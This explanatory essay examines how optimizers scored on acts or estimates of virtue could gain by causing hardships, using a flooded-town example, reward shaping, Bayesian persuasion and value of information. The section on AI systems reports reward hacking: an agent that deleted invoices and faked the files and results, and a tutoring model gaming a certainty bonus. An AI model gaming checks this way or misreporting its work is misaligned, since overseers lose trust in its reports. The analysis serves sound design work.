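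Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known errors of this sort to the form of the extra reward, and showed which form avoids them. Give each state *s* of the world a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*. For the bicycle, this could be higher the closer it is to the goal. When the world moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the extra reward should be

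F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number usually slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring the discount, the extra reward is just the change in potential. Riding towards the goal gains exactly what riding away from it loses, so a full circle gains nothing.

With the discount, the optimizer still gets the same extra reward whether or not it floods the shop. Let an open shop have potential 1 and a closed one potential 0, and let γ be 0.99. A flood closes the shop, which gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. At the next step she reopens it, which gives 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, or about 0.98 after discounting for the delay, for a total of about −0.02. Without a flood, the shop stays open for both steps. Each step gives 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01, and the total is again about −0.02. If the reward counted reopenings instead, the flood would have gained the optimizer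 almost a full point.

The same thing happens over any number of steps, because the potentials in between cancel. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) writes out the sum, which after *T* steps comes to

γ*ᵀ*Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s₀*).

Only the starting state *s₀* and the final state *s_T* are left. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so in the long run every course of action gets the same total. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, individual steps of a loop can still give a nonzero reward. Reopening the shop gives 0.99, for example, but no system can raise its total by looping.

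Because the total is always the same, adding a potential-based reward leaves the best courses of action unchanged. If we know nothing about the environment or the original reward, only potential-based rewards are certain to have this property, apart from changes that rescale the original reward. Another kind of bonus might be harmless in a particular town, but the designer would have to check.

### What the theorem does for an act score

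Potential-based rewards neither favor nor penalize disasters. In the simulated navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a run that ends in lava gets the same total extra reward as one that reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. Likewise, the potential-based score for shops gives the optimizer no incentive to cause or prevent a flood. The objective must include something else, such as the residents' suffering, for the optimizer to favor a dry town.

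The council could put its act score into this form by deducting as much when a shop closes as it adds when the shop reopens. But the score would then reward the optimizer for having shops open rather than for perseverance, since a shop that stayed dry would count as much as one that somebody dug out.

Whether the theorem helps depends on why the council wanted to score acts. If reopening was just a convenient sign that things were going well, the council should have used the potential-based score from the start. If the council thinks acts of perseverance are good in themselves, the loop isn't a technical error, because each flood does produce more of what the council said it valued. The only possible objection is then that the acts are worth less than the harm.

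Crediting only the first act still causes one trial for each resident, because it omits deductions that the formula would make. "Has persevered at least once" is a state that a resident never leaves. If that state has potential 1, the formula gives 0.99 points when she first perseveres and deducts 0.01 at every step afterwards. With discounting, these deductions eventually cancel the whole credit, whereas ordinary first-act credit leaves the optimizer with a gain.

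A score on states avoids loops in a simpler way. Suppose the optimizer gets one point for each week that a shop is open. Over ten weeks without a flood, it gets 10 points. If a flood closes the shop for two of the ten weeks, it gets 8, however bravely the owner reopens. Returning to a good state gives no bonus, and time away from it loses points. Similarly, a score on a resident's actual character wouldn't change if a flood left her as steadfast as before.

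But a trait score uses an estimate of her character, and a flood can change that estimate without changing her character. So the argument about loops doesn't show that a trait score is safe.

### People who made their own emergencies

People sometimes create occasions for heroism too. The clearest case is probably Niels Högel, a German nurse who injected patients with drugs to put them into cardiac arrest. He did this because he enjoyed being able to resuscitate them, according to Euronews (2019), and the broadcaster DW reports that he wanted the admiration a rescue brought him. In June 2019 a court in Oldenburg convicted him of 85 murders at two hospitals between 2000 and 2005 and sentenced him to life in prison.

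The full number of victims is uncertain. WSHU (2019), a US radio station, reports that prosecutors charged him with 100 murders but could not prove 15, and that some possible victims had been cremated before anyone could test their bodies. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *German nurse convicted of killing 85 patients* reports that officials suspected as many as 300 deaths. The murder count also leaves out the patients he revived, whom he saw as his successes.

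Högel created his own occasions to act, since many of his patients would not have needed resuscitating without him. Press accounts describe his rewards as attention, admiration and excitement, and don't mention a formal score. His case shows that someone can keep creating emergencies and being rewarded for responding to them for years in a workplace full of trained observers, but a single case can't show how many people would.

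The U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) describes an FBI study of 25 cases in seven US states and one Canadian province, in which 75 firefighters were responsible for 182 fires. The leading motive was excitement, especially among young firefighters eager to use their training and look like heroes. One man in North Carolina would set fire to an occupied house and then come back to rescue the family. In Tennessee, a former volunteer who wanted his place back planned with six others to burn an empty house so that he could report the fire, but it trapped and killed him.

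Some of the rewards were tied more closely to the number of fires fought or the hours spent fighting them. The Australian Institute of Criminology mentions that a few firefighters start fires for overtime, or because they are paid for each fire they attend. The U.S. Fire Administration gives the example of an out-of-work seasonal firefighter in Arizona charged in 2002 with starting one of the largest wildfires on record. He would reportedly have earned $8 an hour for fighting it.

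In these cases, too, people created the occasion for the act, but the figures are weak. The FBI study looked only at known cases, no national database tracked fires that firefighters set, and the motives were often mixed. Some firefighters wanted revenge on their chief, which has little to do with getting credit for rescues. *Firefighter Arson*, a page by the US National Volunteer Fire Council, infers from media reports that there are probably over 100 arrests a year among more than a million firefighters, or roughly one in 10,000.

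Nearly all firefighters resist the incentive to set house fires that they could then put out. Their restraint doesn't show that the incentive is weak, because they also care about the people in the house and risk prison. An optimizer is held back only by the weight its objective gives to harm.

### Pilots who took more risks

The best statistical evidence about recognition for brave acts comes from the Second World War, where nobody needed to create the danger. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied 5,081 German fighter pilots. The armed forces' daily bulletin occasionally praised a pilot by name, and 43 of the 60 fighter pilots it named were mentioned for the number of planes they had shot down. The study examined what happened to pilots who had once flown in the same squadron as a praised pilot.

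In ordinary months, these former comrades averaged 0.7 victories and died at a rate of 2.7% a month. In the month of a mention, they averaged 1.4 victories and died at a rate of just over 4.1%. When the researchers controlled for factors including the front, aircraft, squadron and month, the increase in victories shrank to a little over a third of a victory, while the risk of death rose by about 75%. The researchers counted all permanent exits from the war as deaths, but could confirm a death in only 2,724 of 4,109 cases. Most of the other pilots had probably been captured or badly wounded.

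Ager and colleagues checked whether something else in the same months, such as heavier fighting, could explain the jump. They looked at the former comrades of pilots with similar records whom the bulletin could have praised but didn't. Those comrades showed no such jump.

According to their logbooks, pilots flew more combat missions after a comrade was mentioned and ran a higher risk of death on each day of combat. The best pilots mostly shot down more planes, while average pilots were more likely to die.

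This is evidence that the pilots took more risks and sought out more of the occasions the war supplied, but not that they created new ones. They were reacting to praise for somebody else, and Ager and colleagues think the main cause was personal rivalry, so the results don't measure how a pilot responds to credit for his own acts. For the town, the closest parallel is a shopkeeper who hears her neighbour praised for reopening and goes back into an unsafe building. An act score that residents know about could have that effect even if the optimizer never touches the sluice.

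One story from the study shows how much a count of victories depends on opportunity. Two leading pilots, Adolf Galland and Werner Mölders, had nearly the same number of victories when Mölders was called to Berlin for three days of meetings. He agreed to go only if Galland was kept from flying for three days too. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, accepted, and grounded one of his best pilots during the Battle of Britain to keep the competition fair.

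### How close AI systems have come

There seem to be fewer well-documented cases of AI systems creating a problem in order to get credit for solving it. The circling bicycle is close, although riding away from the goal harmed nobody. Researchers much more often report *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of this type. It gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that must minimize visible clutter and hides things under tables. Unlike the textbook's cleaner, which makes a mess and then cleans it up, this robot only makes the room look clean.

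*Tmax* (2026), which trains AI agents to carry out tasks on a computer's command line, describes an agent that accidentally deleted the invoices it had to extract figures from. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The agent was covering up the problem rather than solving it, and it scored 0. The case therefore only superficially resembles an agent causing a problem to be rewarded for fixing it.

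Scoring states rather than events gives no reward for a loop, but a system may be able to fake the state. The agent wrote that the evaluation probably checked only the final state, so it would create that state by hand. A resident's character is harder to check than a folder of invoices.

Loops also require a system whose actions affect the problems it faces later. A program that answers one question at a time can rarely do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how AI agents' actions change what they encounter next, giving them repeated chances to exploit small flaws in an objective. The town's optimizer schedules repairs to the flood bank, so it has an unusually large influence on how many acts of perseverance there are to count.

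## When testing people raises a trait score

A trait score doesn't count virtuous acts, but a flood still changes the score because the way each affected person responds is evidence about their trait. In the running example, the probability that a resident is steadfast rises from 0.6 to about 0.818 if she perseveres in a trial and falls to about 0.176 if she gives way. Whether the flood raises the score overall depends on how these increases and decreases balance, and on how the designer converts probabilities into points.

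### Why an honest estimate gains nothing on average

In the simplest trait score, the points are the probability itself. She perseveres with probability 0.66 and gives way with probability 0.34, so the expected score after a trial is

0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60.

Her expected score after the trial equals her score before it. The estimate is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so on average the two cancel exactly.

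They would cancel with any other numbers too. Bayes' rule gave 0.818 by dividing 0.54, the probability that she is steadfast and perseveres, by 0.66. Multiplying by 0.66 gives back the 0.54. The same steps for the other outcome give 0.06, the probability that she is steadfast and gives way. A steadfast person must do one or the other, so the two add up to the 0.6 the optimizer started with. A worse flood, or a reference from her employer, would change the two posteriors but not their average.

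If the objective subtracts suffering, a trial leaves the expected score at 0.60 − *c*, so any suffering lowers it. Without that subtraction, a flood doesn't change the expected score, so the optimizer has no reason to open the sluice or to mend the flood bank. If the objective counts the cost of repairs, the optimizer will leave the crack alone.

The posterior is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. Intuitively, as Liang (2022) explains in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, if you expect new evidence to change your mind in a particular direction, you should have changed it already.

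Because this holds at every stage, scheduling trials cleverly doesn't raise the average trait score. Giving a second trial only to residents who gave way in the first raised the average under the rate score. Under the trait score, it leaves 66% of residents at 0.818, about 14% at 0.391 (they gave way and then persevered) and about 20% at 0.030 (they gave way twice), so the average is still 0.60. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "unriggable" when a system's choice of actions can't change its expectation of what it will eventually believe its goal should be. That expectation is also a martingale.

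The argument depends on four assumptions. The optimizer's figures of 0.9 and 0.3 must be right, since testing can raise an estimate based on wrong figures. The flood must not change people's characters. The optimizer must have no later decision in which knowing who is steadfast would help it. Finally, the score must be *linear*, meaning it is the probability itself or a straight-line function of it, such as ten times the probability. Designers can easily break this last condition without noticing, and breaking it is enough to once again give the optimizer a reason to cause floods.

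### Pass marks

Suppose the council awards one point for each resident whom the optimizer can certify as steadfast with a probability of at least 0.8. Before a trial, the resident's probability of being steadfast is 0.6, so she earns nothing. If she perseveres, it rises to 0.818 and she earns the point. If she gives way, the score stays at 0. A trial therefore raises the expected score from 0 to 0.66, and the optimizer gains from causing one whenever *c* is below 0.66.

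An act score worth one point would also give 0.66 for her first trial, so the council's trait score creates the same incentive it was chosen to avoid.

Once she has her certificate, the optimizer has a reason to protect her, because a second trial could only take the certificate away, with probability 0.21. A resident who gave way the first time would now need three acts of perseverance in a row to reach 0.8, and she has about a 15% chance of that. The optimizer will stop testing her unless each trial causes less than about 0.09 points of suffering.

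Raising the pass mark can put residents through more hardship. At a pass mark of 0.9, one act of perseverance is not enough, but two in a row raise a resident's score to 0.931. If the optimizer stops testing anyone who gives way, it certifies 52% of residents, and residents go through an average of 1.66 trials each. Testing is worthwhile for the optimizer if *c* is below about 0.31. The stricter standard therefore protects residents from severe trials but exposes them to a longer series of mild ones.

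A pass mark of 0.5 has the opposite effect. The resident at 0.6 already has her certificate, so a trial lowers her expected score from 1 to 0.66. The optimizer will therefore mend the flood bank. As with the penalty for giving way, it will also avoid harmless evidence that might lower her estimate below 0.5, such as a course with a demanding exam. In a town of 1,000 such residents, the score would be 1,000 certificates, although the optimizer's own estimates put the expected number of steadfast residents at only 600.

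The effect of a pass mark also depends on the optimizer's prior for each person. Suppose the optimizer gives newcomers a prior of 0.4 because it has less evidence about them. One act of perseverance would raise its estimate for a newcomer to 0.667, and she has a 0.54 chance of persevering if tested. With the pass mark at 0.5, a trial therefore raises her expected score from 0 to 0.54, so the optimizer would test newcomers while protecting the established families from trials.

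### Curved scores

A score can also follow a smooth curve as the probability changes. A council that values a few outstanding characters over many doubtful ones might square the probability. One that cares most about residents with the lowest estimates might take the square root, which gives more weight to increases from a low level. The table compares these two scores with the earlier ones, before subtracting any suffering.

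| Score for a resident at probability *p* | Before a trial | Expected after a trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| *p*² | 0.360 | 0.452 | +0.092 |
| √*p* | 0.775 | 0.740 | −0.035 |
| 1 point if *p* is at least 0.8 | 0 | 0.66 | +0.66 |
| 1 point if *p* is at least 0.5 | 1 | 0.66 | −0.34 |

A graph of the score against the probability explains every row. A trial moves the probability from 0.6 to either 0.176 or 0.818. If a straight line joins the points on the graph at those two probabilities, the expected score after the trial is the line's height at 0.6. The trial raises the expected score if the graph is below the line there, and lowers it if the graph is above.

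A graph is *convex*, like the square, if it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and *concave*, like the square root, if it never drops below that line. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the general rule in *Bayesian Persuasion*. No test can raise the expected value of a concave score, whatever the prior. If the score is convex and not a straight line, some test can raise its expected value from any prior that leaves some doubt. A test that settles the question completely is best for a strictly convex score, while a strictly concave score does best with no test.

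For the squared score, the gain of 0.092 is exactly the variance of the estimate after the trial, which measures how far the estimate is likely to move. The score therefore rewards movement in either direction, and it gives a larger reward for more revealing trials. A lemma in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) shows that more informative evidence spreads the possible posteriors more widely around the same average, which never lowers the expected value of a convex score. The optimizer would look for floods of intermediate severity, since those reveal the most.

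The AI might also keep looking for more information. *Convex order and preservation of convexity for Bayesian posterior updates* (2026) proves that Bayesian updating preserves convexity, so more information still raises a convex score on average when further observations are to come. But the gains get smaller. A second trial raises the expected squared score by 0.048 if the resident persevered in the first, and by 0.032 if she gave way. However many trials she faces, the total expected gain can't exceed 0.24, the value of complete certainty, whereas a count of acts has no upper limit.

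That ceiling is less reassuring if the council awards the points every week, because the suffering counts once while the higher expected score recurs. Over a year, 0.092 points a week adds up to about 4.8, so causing a trial with 1 point of suffering would produce a large net gain. The linear score gains nothing in any week, so awarding it more often makes no difference.

The way a designer combines residents' probabilities into one score can make testing raise or lower the expected score. Suppose two people each have a 0.6 probability of being steadfast. If the council scores the town by its most steadfast resident, testing one of them raises the expected score from 0.6 to 0.744, because a good result raises the highest probability and a bad one leaves it at 0.6, the other person's probability. If the council scores the town by its least steadfast resident, the same test lowers the expected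 score to 0.456. Adding or averaging the probabilities avoids both problems.

Economists study the concave case when they ask whether a politician can make an official work harder by running a pilot scheme. In the example that opens Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, the official works harder the better he expects the policy to be, but each improvement in his expectation adds less effort than the one before. If the politician and the official start with the same prior, no pilot can increase his effort on average. The paper then considers people who start with different priors. Because the result assumes a shared prior, a designer can't rely on it when the council's evaluator and the optimizer disagree.

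### Rewarding certainty

A designer may also want the optimizer to be sure of its estimates, and give it a bonus for reducing uncertainty. The usual measure is Shannon's *entropy*, which for a yes-or-no question is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. With a 0.6 probability that the resident is steadfast, it is 0.971 bits. A trial leaves 0.684 bits if she perseveres and 0.672 if she gives way, for an average of 0.680, so the expected reduction is 0.291 bits. Entropy is concave, so its reduction is a convex score, and every trial that reveals anything about her earns some of the bonus, whether or not she turns out to be steadfast.

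The idea of valuing information for itself comes from statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's work to measure how much an experimenter can expect to learn from an experiment, given what they already know. He applied the measure to designing experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. The measure is now standard, and Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list optimal experimental design among its many uses.

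*On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) describes the usual procedure as choosing the experiment that maximizes a measure of information, "setting aside experimental costs". That simplification is reasonable for a statistician who can add the budget afterwards. In the town, it means ignoring the suffering. The calm day described earlier reduces uncertainty by only about 0.001 bits, so one flood provides as much information as roughly 240 such days.

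Researchers have given AI systems the same aim. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, includes "knowledge-seeking" agents, some of which have no goal except to gain information in this sense. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts these information-seeking agents with agents that seek unpredictable observations, and notes that noise distracts the second kind from learning about their environment.

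In the town example, a noisy trial could be a flood so chaotic that everyone has a 0.5 chance of reopening, whether or not they are steadfast. The outcome would carry one bit of surprise but no information about anyone's character. The ordinary trial carries 0.925 bits of surprise, of which 0.291 are about character. A bonus for surprise would favour the chaotic flood over the ordinary trial, while Lindley's measure would score the flood at zero.

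*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested bonuses of this kind on a language model acting as a teacher. Another model played students, each with a preferred way of learning that the teacher had to discover. A third model read the conversation and estimated the student's preference, and some bonuses depended on how much probability it gave to the real one. When the teacher earned a bonus for each increase in that probability, a judging model found its conversations better suited to the student than the ordinary teacher's 75% of the time.

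Rewarding the teacher for accuracy at every turn, instead of for improvements, led it to prolong conversations, which made them worse. The judge preferred one of the improvement-based versions in 81% of quality comparisons. This is the same problem as awarding a trait score every week, except that the teacher could also increase the number of awards by adding turns.

A bonus for certainty alone caused a different problem. The teacher seemed to steer conversations so that the third model would confidently assign every student to the same type. In one conversation, the student asked for stories but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues partly blame the main reward, which ignored what the student wanted, and recommend bonuses that depend on the right answer. They knew the right answer because they had assigned the preferences themselves. The council could only use a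 bonus for certainty, since nobody can supply the right answer for a resident's character.

Wan and colleagues also cite a result that extends potential-based rewards to a system's beliefs. Suppose the potential is 1 minus the uncertainty in bits, so that it is 0.029 before a trial and 0.320 on average afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a trial earns about 0.288 points immediately and loses about 0.317 over later steps, for a total of −0.029. The total is also −0.029 if the optimizer leaves the resident alone, so the bonus gives it no lasting reason to test her, though it may help a system learn faster in training. This holds only if the objective runs long enough for the deductions to add up. If the council's contract for the system ends after a few steps, the system keeps most of the 0.288 points.

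### When the optimizer designs the test

So far the optimizer has had only one kind of trial available. A system that schedules repairs and awards grants can usually raise the score further by adjusting how hard the trial is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper is mainly about how much can be gained this way when everyone is honest.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. The judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. She always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation reveals the whole truth. But the prosecutor can choose an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge's probability of guilt rises to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. She therefore convicts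 60% of the time, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and he reports its result in full.

The same method works on the council's pass mark of 0.8. The average estimate has to stay at 0.6, and every certified resident needs an estimate of at least 0.8, so the optimizer can certify at most 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of residents. To reach that limit, it needs a trial that all the steadfast people and 37.5% of the others pass. Of 1,000 residents, 600 steadfast people and 150 others would then get certificates, and 600 / 750 is exactly 0.8. A perfectly accurate test would certify only 600 people, and the ordinary flood would certify 660.

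An optimizer pursuing this objective would make its floods somewhat easier to recover from. It might provide pumps and loans until every steadfast shopkeeper reopened, along with about three in eight of the others. An outside observer could mistake this for good disaster relief.

Checking the optimizer's honesty would not reveal the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the person designing the test can't hide or distort its results, and they show that relaxing this assumption never helps him against a rational judge. Kamenica (2019) adds that the outcomes stay the same if he publicly chooses how much to find out and then discloses only what he likes, provided the judge can verify what he discloses. So 75% is a ceiling when the evaluator knows the test's design and has the right prior. The pattern of results is more revealing than any false report would be. With the optimizer's best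 test, the people who pass are exactly as likely to have the trait as the pass mark requires, and the people who fail certainly lack it.

Including suffering in the objective makes the best test gentler, but the optimizer may still test people. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the method to tests that carry a penalty proportional to the uncertainty they are expected to remove. If each bit of uncertainty removed adds 1 point of suffering, the optimizer's best test certifies about 64% of residents and leaves those who fail at about 0.24. Some test remains worthwhile until the penalty reaches about 7.6 points per bit, because the optimizer can choose one that rarely certifies anyone but causes very little suffering. These figures assume that tests that reveal less also cause less hardship, which is more plausible for delayed permits than for floods.

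Real optimizers would also find it hard to set pass rates this precisely. In *bayesian persuasion*, a forum post that connects the model to worries about persuasive AI, an economist expects listing the possible states of the world to be practically impossible in most cases. But an optimizer can gain from testing people without solving the problem exactly, since the ordinary flood already certifies 66% without fine-tuning.

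### Choosing the shape of the score

The safest score is linear. It adds up each resident's probability of being steadfast and subtracts the suffering. In the town of 1,000, the optimizer would be scored on the expected number of steadfast residents, 600, instead of the number who hold a certificate. The council can still publish the certificates, as long as they don't raise the optimizer's score.

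A council that has a good reason to curve the score can apply the curve to the trait instead of the estimate. Suppose perseverance comes in degrees, and a resident is equally likely to have a level of 25 or 100. The council takes square roots because it thinks increases from a low level matter most. If the optimizer averages the levels first, it gets 62.5, whose square root is about 7.9. A test that revealed her level would change her score to 5 or 10, an average of 7.5, so the optimizer avoids the test. If it takes the square roots first and then averages them, her score is 7.5 before the test and 7.5 on average after it. The council still favors helping people with low levels, and the optimizer has no reason to seek or avoid evidence about them.

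The behaviour of an existing system can indicate whether it rewards acts of virtue or estimates the underlying trait. The most useful evidence is what happens to a resident after she has persevered once.

| Shape of the score | Whom the optimizer tests | After a resident perseveres |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark above most estimates | People close enough below it to pass | She gets her certificate, and the trials stop |
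| Pass mark below most estimates | Only the few people below it | If she is now above it, the optimizer shields her |
| Square of the probability, or a bonus for certainty | People it is unsure about | Mild trials may continue until it is nearly sure |
| Square root of the probability | Nobody | It avoids further evidence, including harmless records |

A linear score should not produce any of these patterns by itself. But an optimizer that also decides who gets a grant or who runs the pumps may still test people, because the results would help it choose.

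## When knowledge of a person's character is worth a hardship

Suppose the council adopts the linear trait score, so a trial doesn't change the expected score. The council also lets the optimizer assign jobs and adds points for how well people do them. The town needs people to run the pumps during floods. A steadfast resident in that job adds 10 points because she stays at the pumps all night, while anyone else subtracts 10 points because he goes home halfway through and the low streets flood. The optimizer can instead give a resident an office job, which adds 3 points whatever her character.

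If she is steadfast with probability 0.6, putting her on the pumps is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, so the optimizer gives her the office job. A trial would give it more information before it chooses.

| What the optimizer has seen | Probability | Her value on the pumps | Her value in the office | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| She persevered in a trial | 0.66 | 6.36 | 3 | 6.36 |
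| She gave way in a trial | 0.34 | −6.47 | 3 | 3 |

The expected result is 0.66 × 6.36 + 0.34 × 3 = 5.22 points with a trial and 3 points without one. The difference of 2.22 points is the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before deciding. The optimizer gains from causing the trial whenever the suffering is below 2.22 points.

This is an *information incentive*, a reason to act on the world because the result will be useful to know. It is harder to dismiss than the incentive from a pass mark, because better pump crews keep the town drier, while a certificate by itself benefits nobody. A council that judged the optimizer only by the quality of the crews would be pleased with it.

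### Why free information never hurts

A trial has value only if its result could change the decision. Without a trial, the optimizer would put someone on the pumps if its estimate were above 0.65. A resident at 0.95 would get the job even if she gave way in one trial, and a resident at 0.2 wouldn't get it even if she persevered, so testing either gains nothing. A single trial has value for estimates between about 0.38 and 0.93, and is worth the most, 2.73 points, at 0.65. The optimizer would therefore impose trials on borderline candidates shortly before appointments.

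Within those limits, learning more before a decision never lowers the expected result, as long as the learning is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the best-known proof, published by I. J. Good in 1967, and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The argument is short. Someone who decides now has to pick one act and accept its average result. Someone who waits for the evidence can still pick that same act whatever happens, and can also switch if another act turns out to look better. If *e* stands for a possible result of the trial and U(*A* | *e*) for the expected value of act *A* given that result, then

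max over *A* of Σ P(*e*) U(*A* | *e*) ≤ Σ P(*e*) × [max over *A* of U(*A* | *e*)].

For the pumps, the left side is 3 and the right side is 5.22. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a rumour that a shopkeeper has reopened.

Evidence is "free" here if getting it loses nothing under the decision-maker's own objective. If the council left suffering out of that objective, a flood is free evidence, and an optimizer that follows the theorem has no reason to avoid it.

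*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the proof's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. The proof also depends on other assumptions, including that gathering the evidence doesn't change what the acts would achieve. That assumption would fail if a flood left the best candidate too exhausted to work the pumps.

### The limit on what one decision can justify

If the optimizer had perfect information about her character, it would put her on the pumps if she was steadfast and in the office if not. The expected value would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2 points, which is 4.2 more than deciding without evidence. So a series of trials held only to inform this appointment can't be worth more than 4.2 points in total.

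The gains also shrink as evidence accumulates. If she perseveres in the first trial, a second is worth 1.08 points. If she gives way, a second trial by itself is worth nothing, because even perseverance would only bring the estimate back up to 0.39. When each trial causes 1 point of suffering, the optimizer puts her through at most two. Under an act score of 2 points, by contrast, the gain from another trial rises each time she perseveres, from 0.58 points after one act of perseverance to 0.72 after two.

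But the limit grows in proportion to the stakes. If every figure for the two jobs were a hundred times larger, as it might be for someone controlling a dam above a city, a trial would be worth up to 222 points. An information incentive doesn't justify suffering out of proportion to the decision, but it could justify great suffering when enough depends on that decision.

One trial can also inform many decisions. The same result might help the optimizer choose who manages the relief fund, who gets a long-term loan and who takes over the school, and a system that runs most of a town makes many such decisions. If ten of them are each like the one about the pumps, one trial is worth 22.2 points. This mostly makes the optimizer willing to cause a harsher trial, since it can reuse the result.

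The limit can also be exceeded if people's characters change. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that illness, bereavement or something else resets a resident's character, leaving her steadfast with probability 0.6. If she persevered in a trial, the optimizer's estimate that she is steadfast starts at 0.82 and falls towards 0.6, and another trial becomes more useful each year. If the optimizer makes a new appointment each year, considers only that appointment, and causes 2 points of suffering per trial, it would test her again after three years. If she had given way, it would wait 14 years, because its estimate would first have to rise back to about 0.58. The number of trials over a lifetime then has no fixed limit, though the rate at which character changes still limits how often they happen.

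The optimizer also has to tell drift from noise. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same questions twice, two weeks apart. People gave the same answer to only 79.5% of the items from a general social survey, but their scores on five broad personality traits correlated at 0.95. Few people's characters can have changed in two weeks, so much of the change in individual answers was presumably noise. An optimizer that treated that noise as drift would retest people too often.

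New arrivals and children growing up give the optimizer more people to learn about. How much that matters depends on the number of jobs. If the town needs only one more person on the pumps, giving every resident one trial gains at most about 3.4 points, since the estimate for the best candidate would still be only 0.82. With 1,000 residents, a flood would be worthwhile only if it caused each of them less than 0.0034 points of suffering. The optimizer would do better by testing a short list, which makes targeted trials such as delayed permits more likely than floods. Under the act score, by contrast, a flood earns more when it reaches more people.

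### How hard a trial the optimizer would choose

The optimizer may be able to adjust how hard a trial is. Item response theory, which psychologists use to design tests, shows which difficulty tells it most. In a common version, a person at level θ passes a test item of difficulty *b* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the item separates people above its difficulty from people below it. The information that the item gives about her level is *a*²P(1 − P). This is largest when she is as likely to fail as to pass. If *a* is 1.5, the figures are as follows.

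| Her chance of passing | Information from one trial |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5625 |
| 90% | 0.2025 |
| 99% | 0.022 |

One trial that she fails half the time provides as much information as about 25 trials that she passes 99% of the time.

P depends only on the gap between her level and the trial's difficulty, so if she is one unit stronger, the most informative trial is one unit harder. An adaptive school exam works the same way, but there a good student only faces a few difficult algebra questions. In the town, someone who copes well with a broken lift might next lose her grant, and if she copes with that too, the optimizer would have to find something worse. People who bear hardship well would get the harshest trials, even though the objective gives no credit for bearing it.

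The pattern is weaker if the optimizer's objective is only to determine whether she is strong enough for the pumps. The most informative trial is then one that tests for the strength the job requires, so every candidate for the job would face roughly the same trial.

Counting the suffering also helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose, for illustration, that suffering doubles with each unit of difficulty and that the optimizer maximizes information per unit of suffering. It then chooses a trial that the person has a 73% chance of passing, which is milder than if it ignored suffering. But the 73% is the same for everyone, so a stronger person still gets a harder trial.

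### A persistence test that needs people to struggle

Ventura and Shute measured persistence with a physics game, *Newton's Playground*, which gives some evidence that difficulty matters in practice. Players get a ball to a balloon by drawing ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards that obey the laws of physics. The 74 problems get progressively harder. A player earns a silver trophy for any solution and a gold one for a solution that uses few objects. The players were eighth and ninth graders who played in five sessions over two weeks. Each received $25, and whoever won the most gold trophies received another $25.

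For each problem a student never solved, the researchers added up the time from all her attempts, then averaged the totals. They later combined this average with the time spent on silver solutions because the two were correlated. For comparison, the students took a separate test that mixed seven impossible anagrams and picture puzzles with seven easy ones. They could skip a puzzle at any point, and their score was the time they spent on the impossible ones.

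The two measures of persistence correlated at 0.51 among the 70 students who won the fewest gold trophies, and so had to struggle, but at only 0.22 among the other 84. Ventura and Shute conclude that "to persist one must be challenged". The difference between the correlations is only just statistically significant by a standard test, so the finding needs repeating. Still, item response theory would lead us to expect it, since a student who finds the game easy has few chances to give up.

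Among the students who struggled, persistence in the game also predicted scores on a later physics test, even after the researchers controlled for earlier knowledge, enjoyment and gaming experience. Persistence in the game was almost unrelated to how persistent the students said they were. In Ventura and Shute's earlier study with anagrams and riddles, time on unsolved problems did correlate with how persistent people said they were, so it isn't clear how far questionnaires can replace the frustrating puzzles. Scianna, Martinez-Gomez and Kim, in *Ecological vs. Construct Validity of Persistence in Game-Based Assessment*, also ask whether such measures match what teachers mean by persistence.

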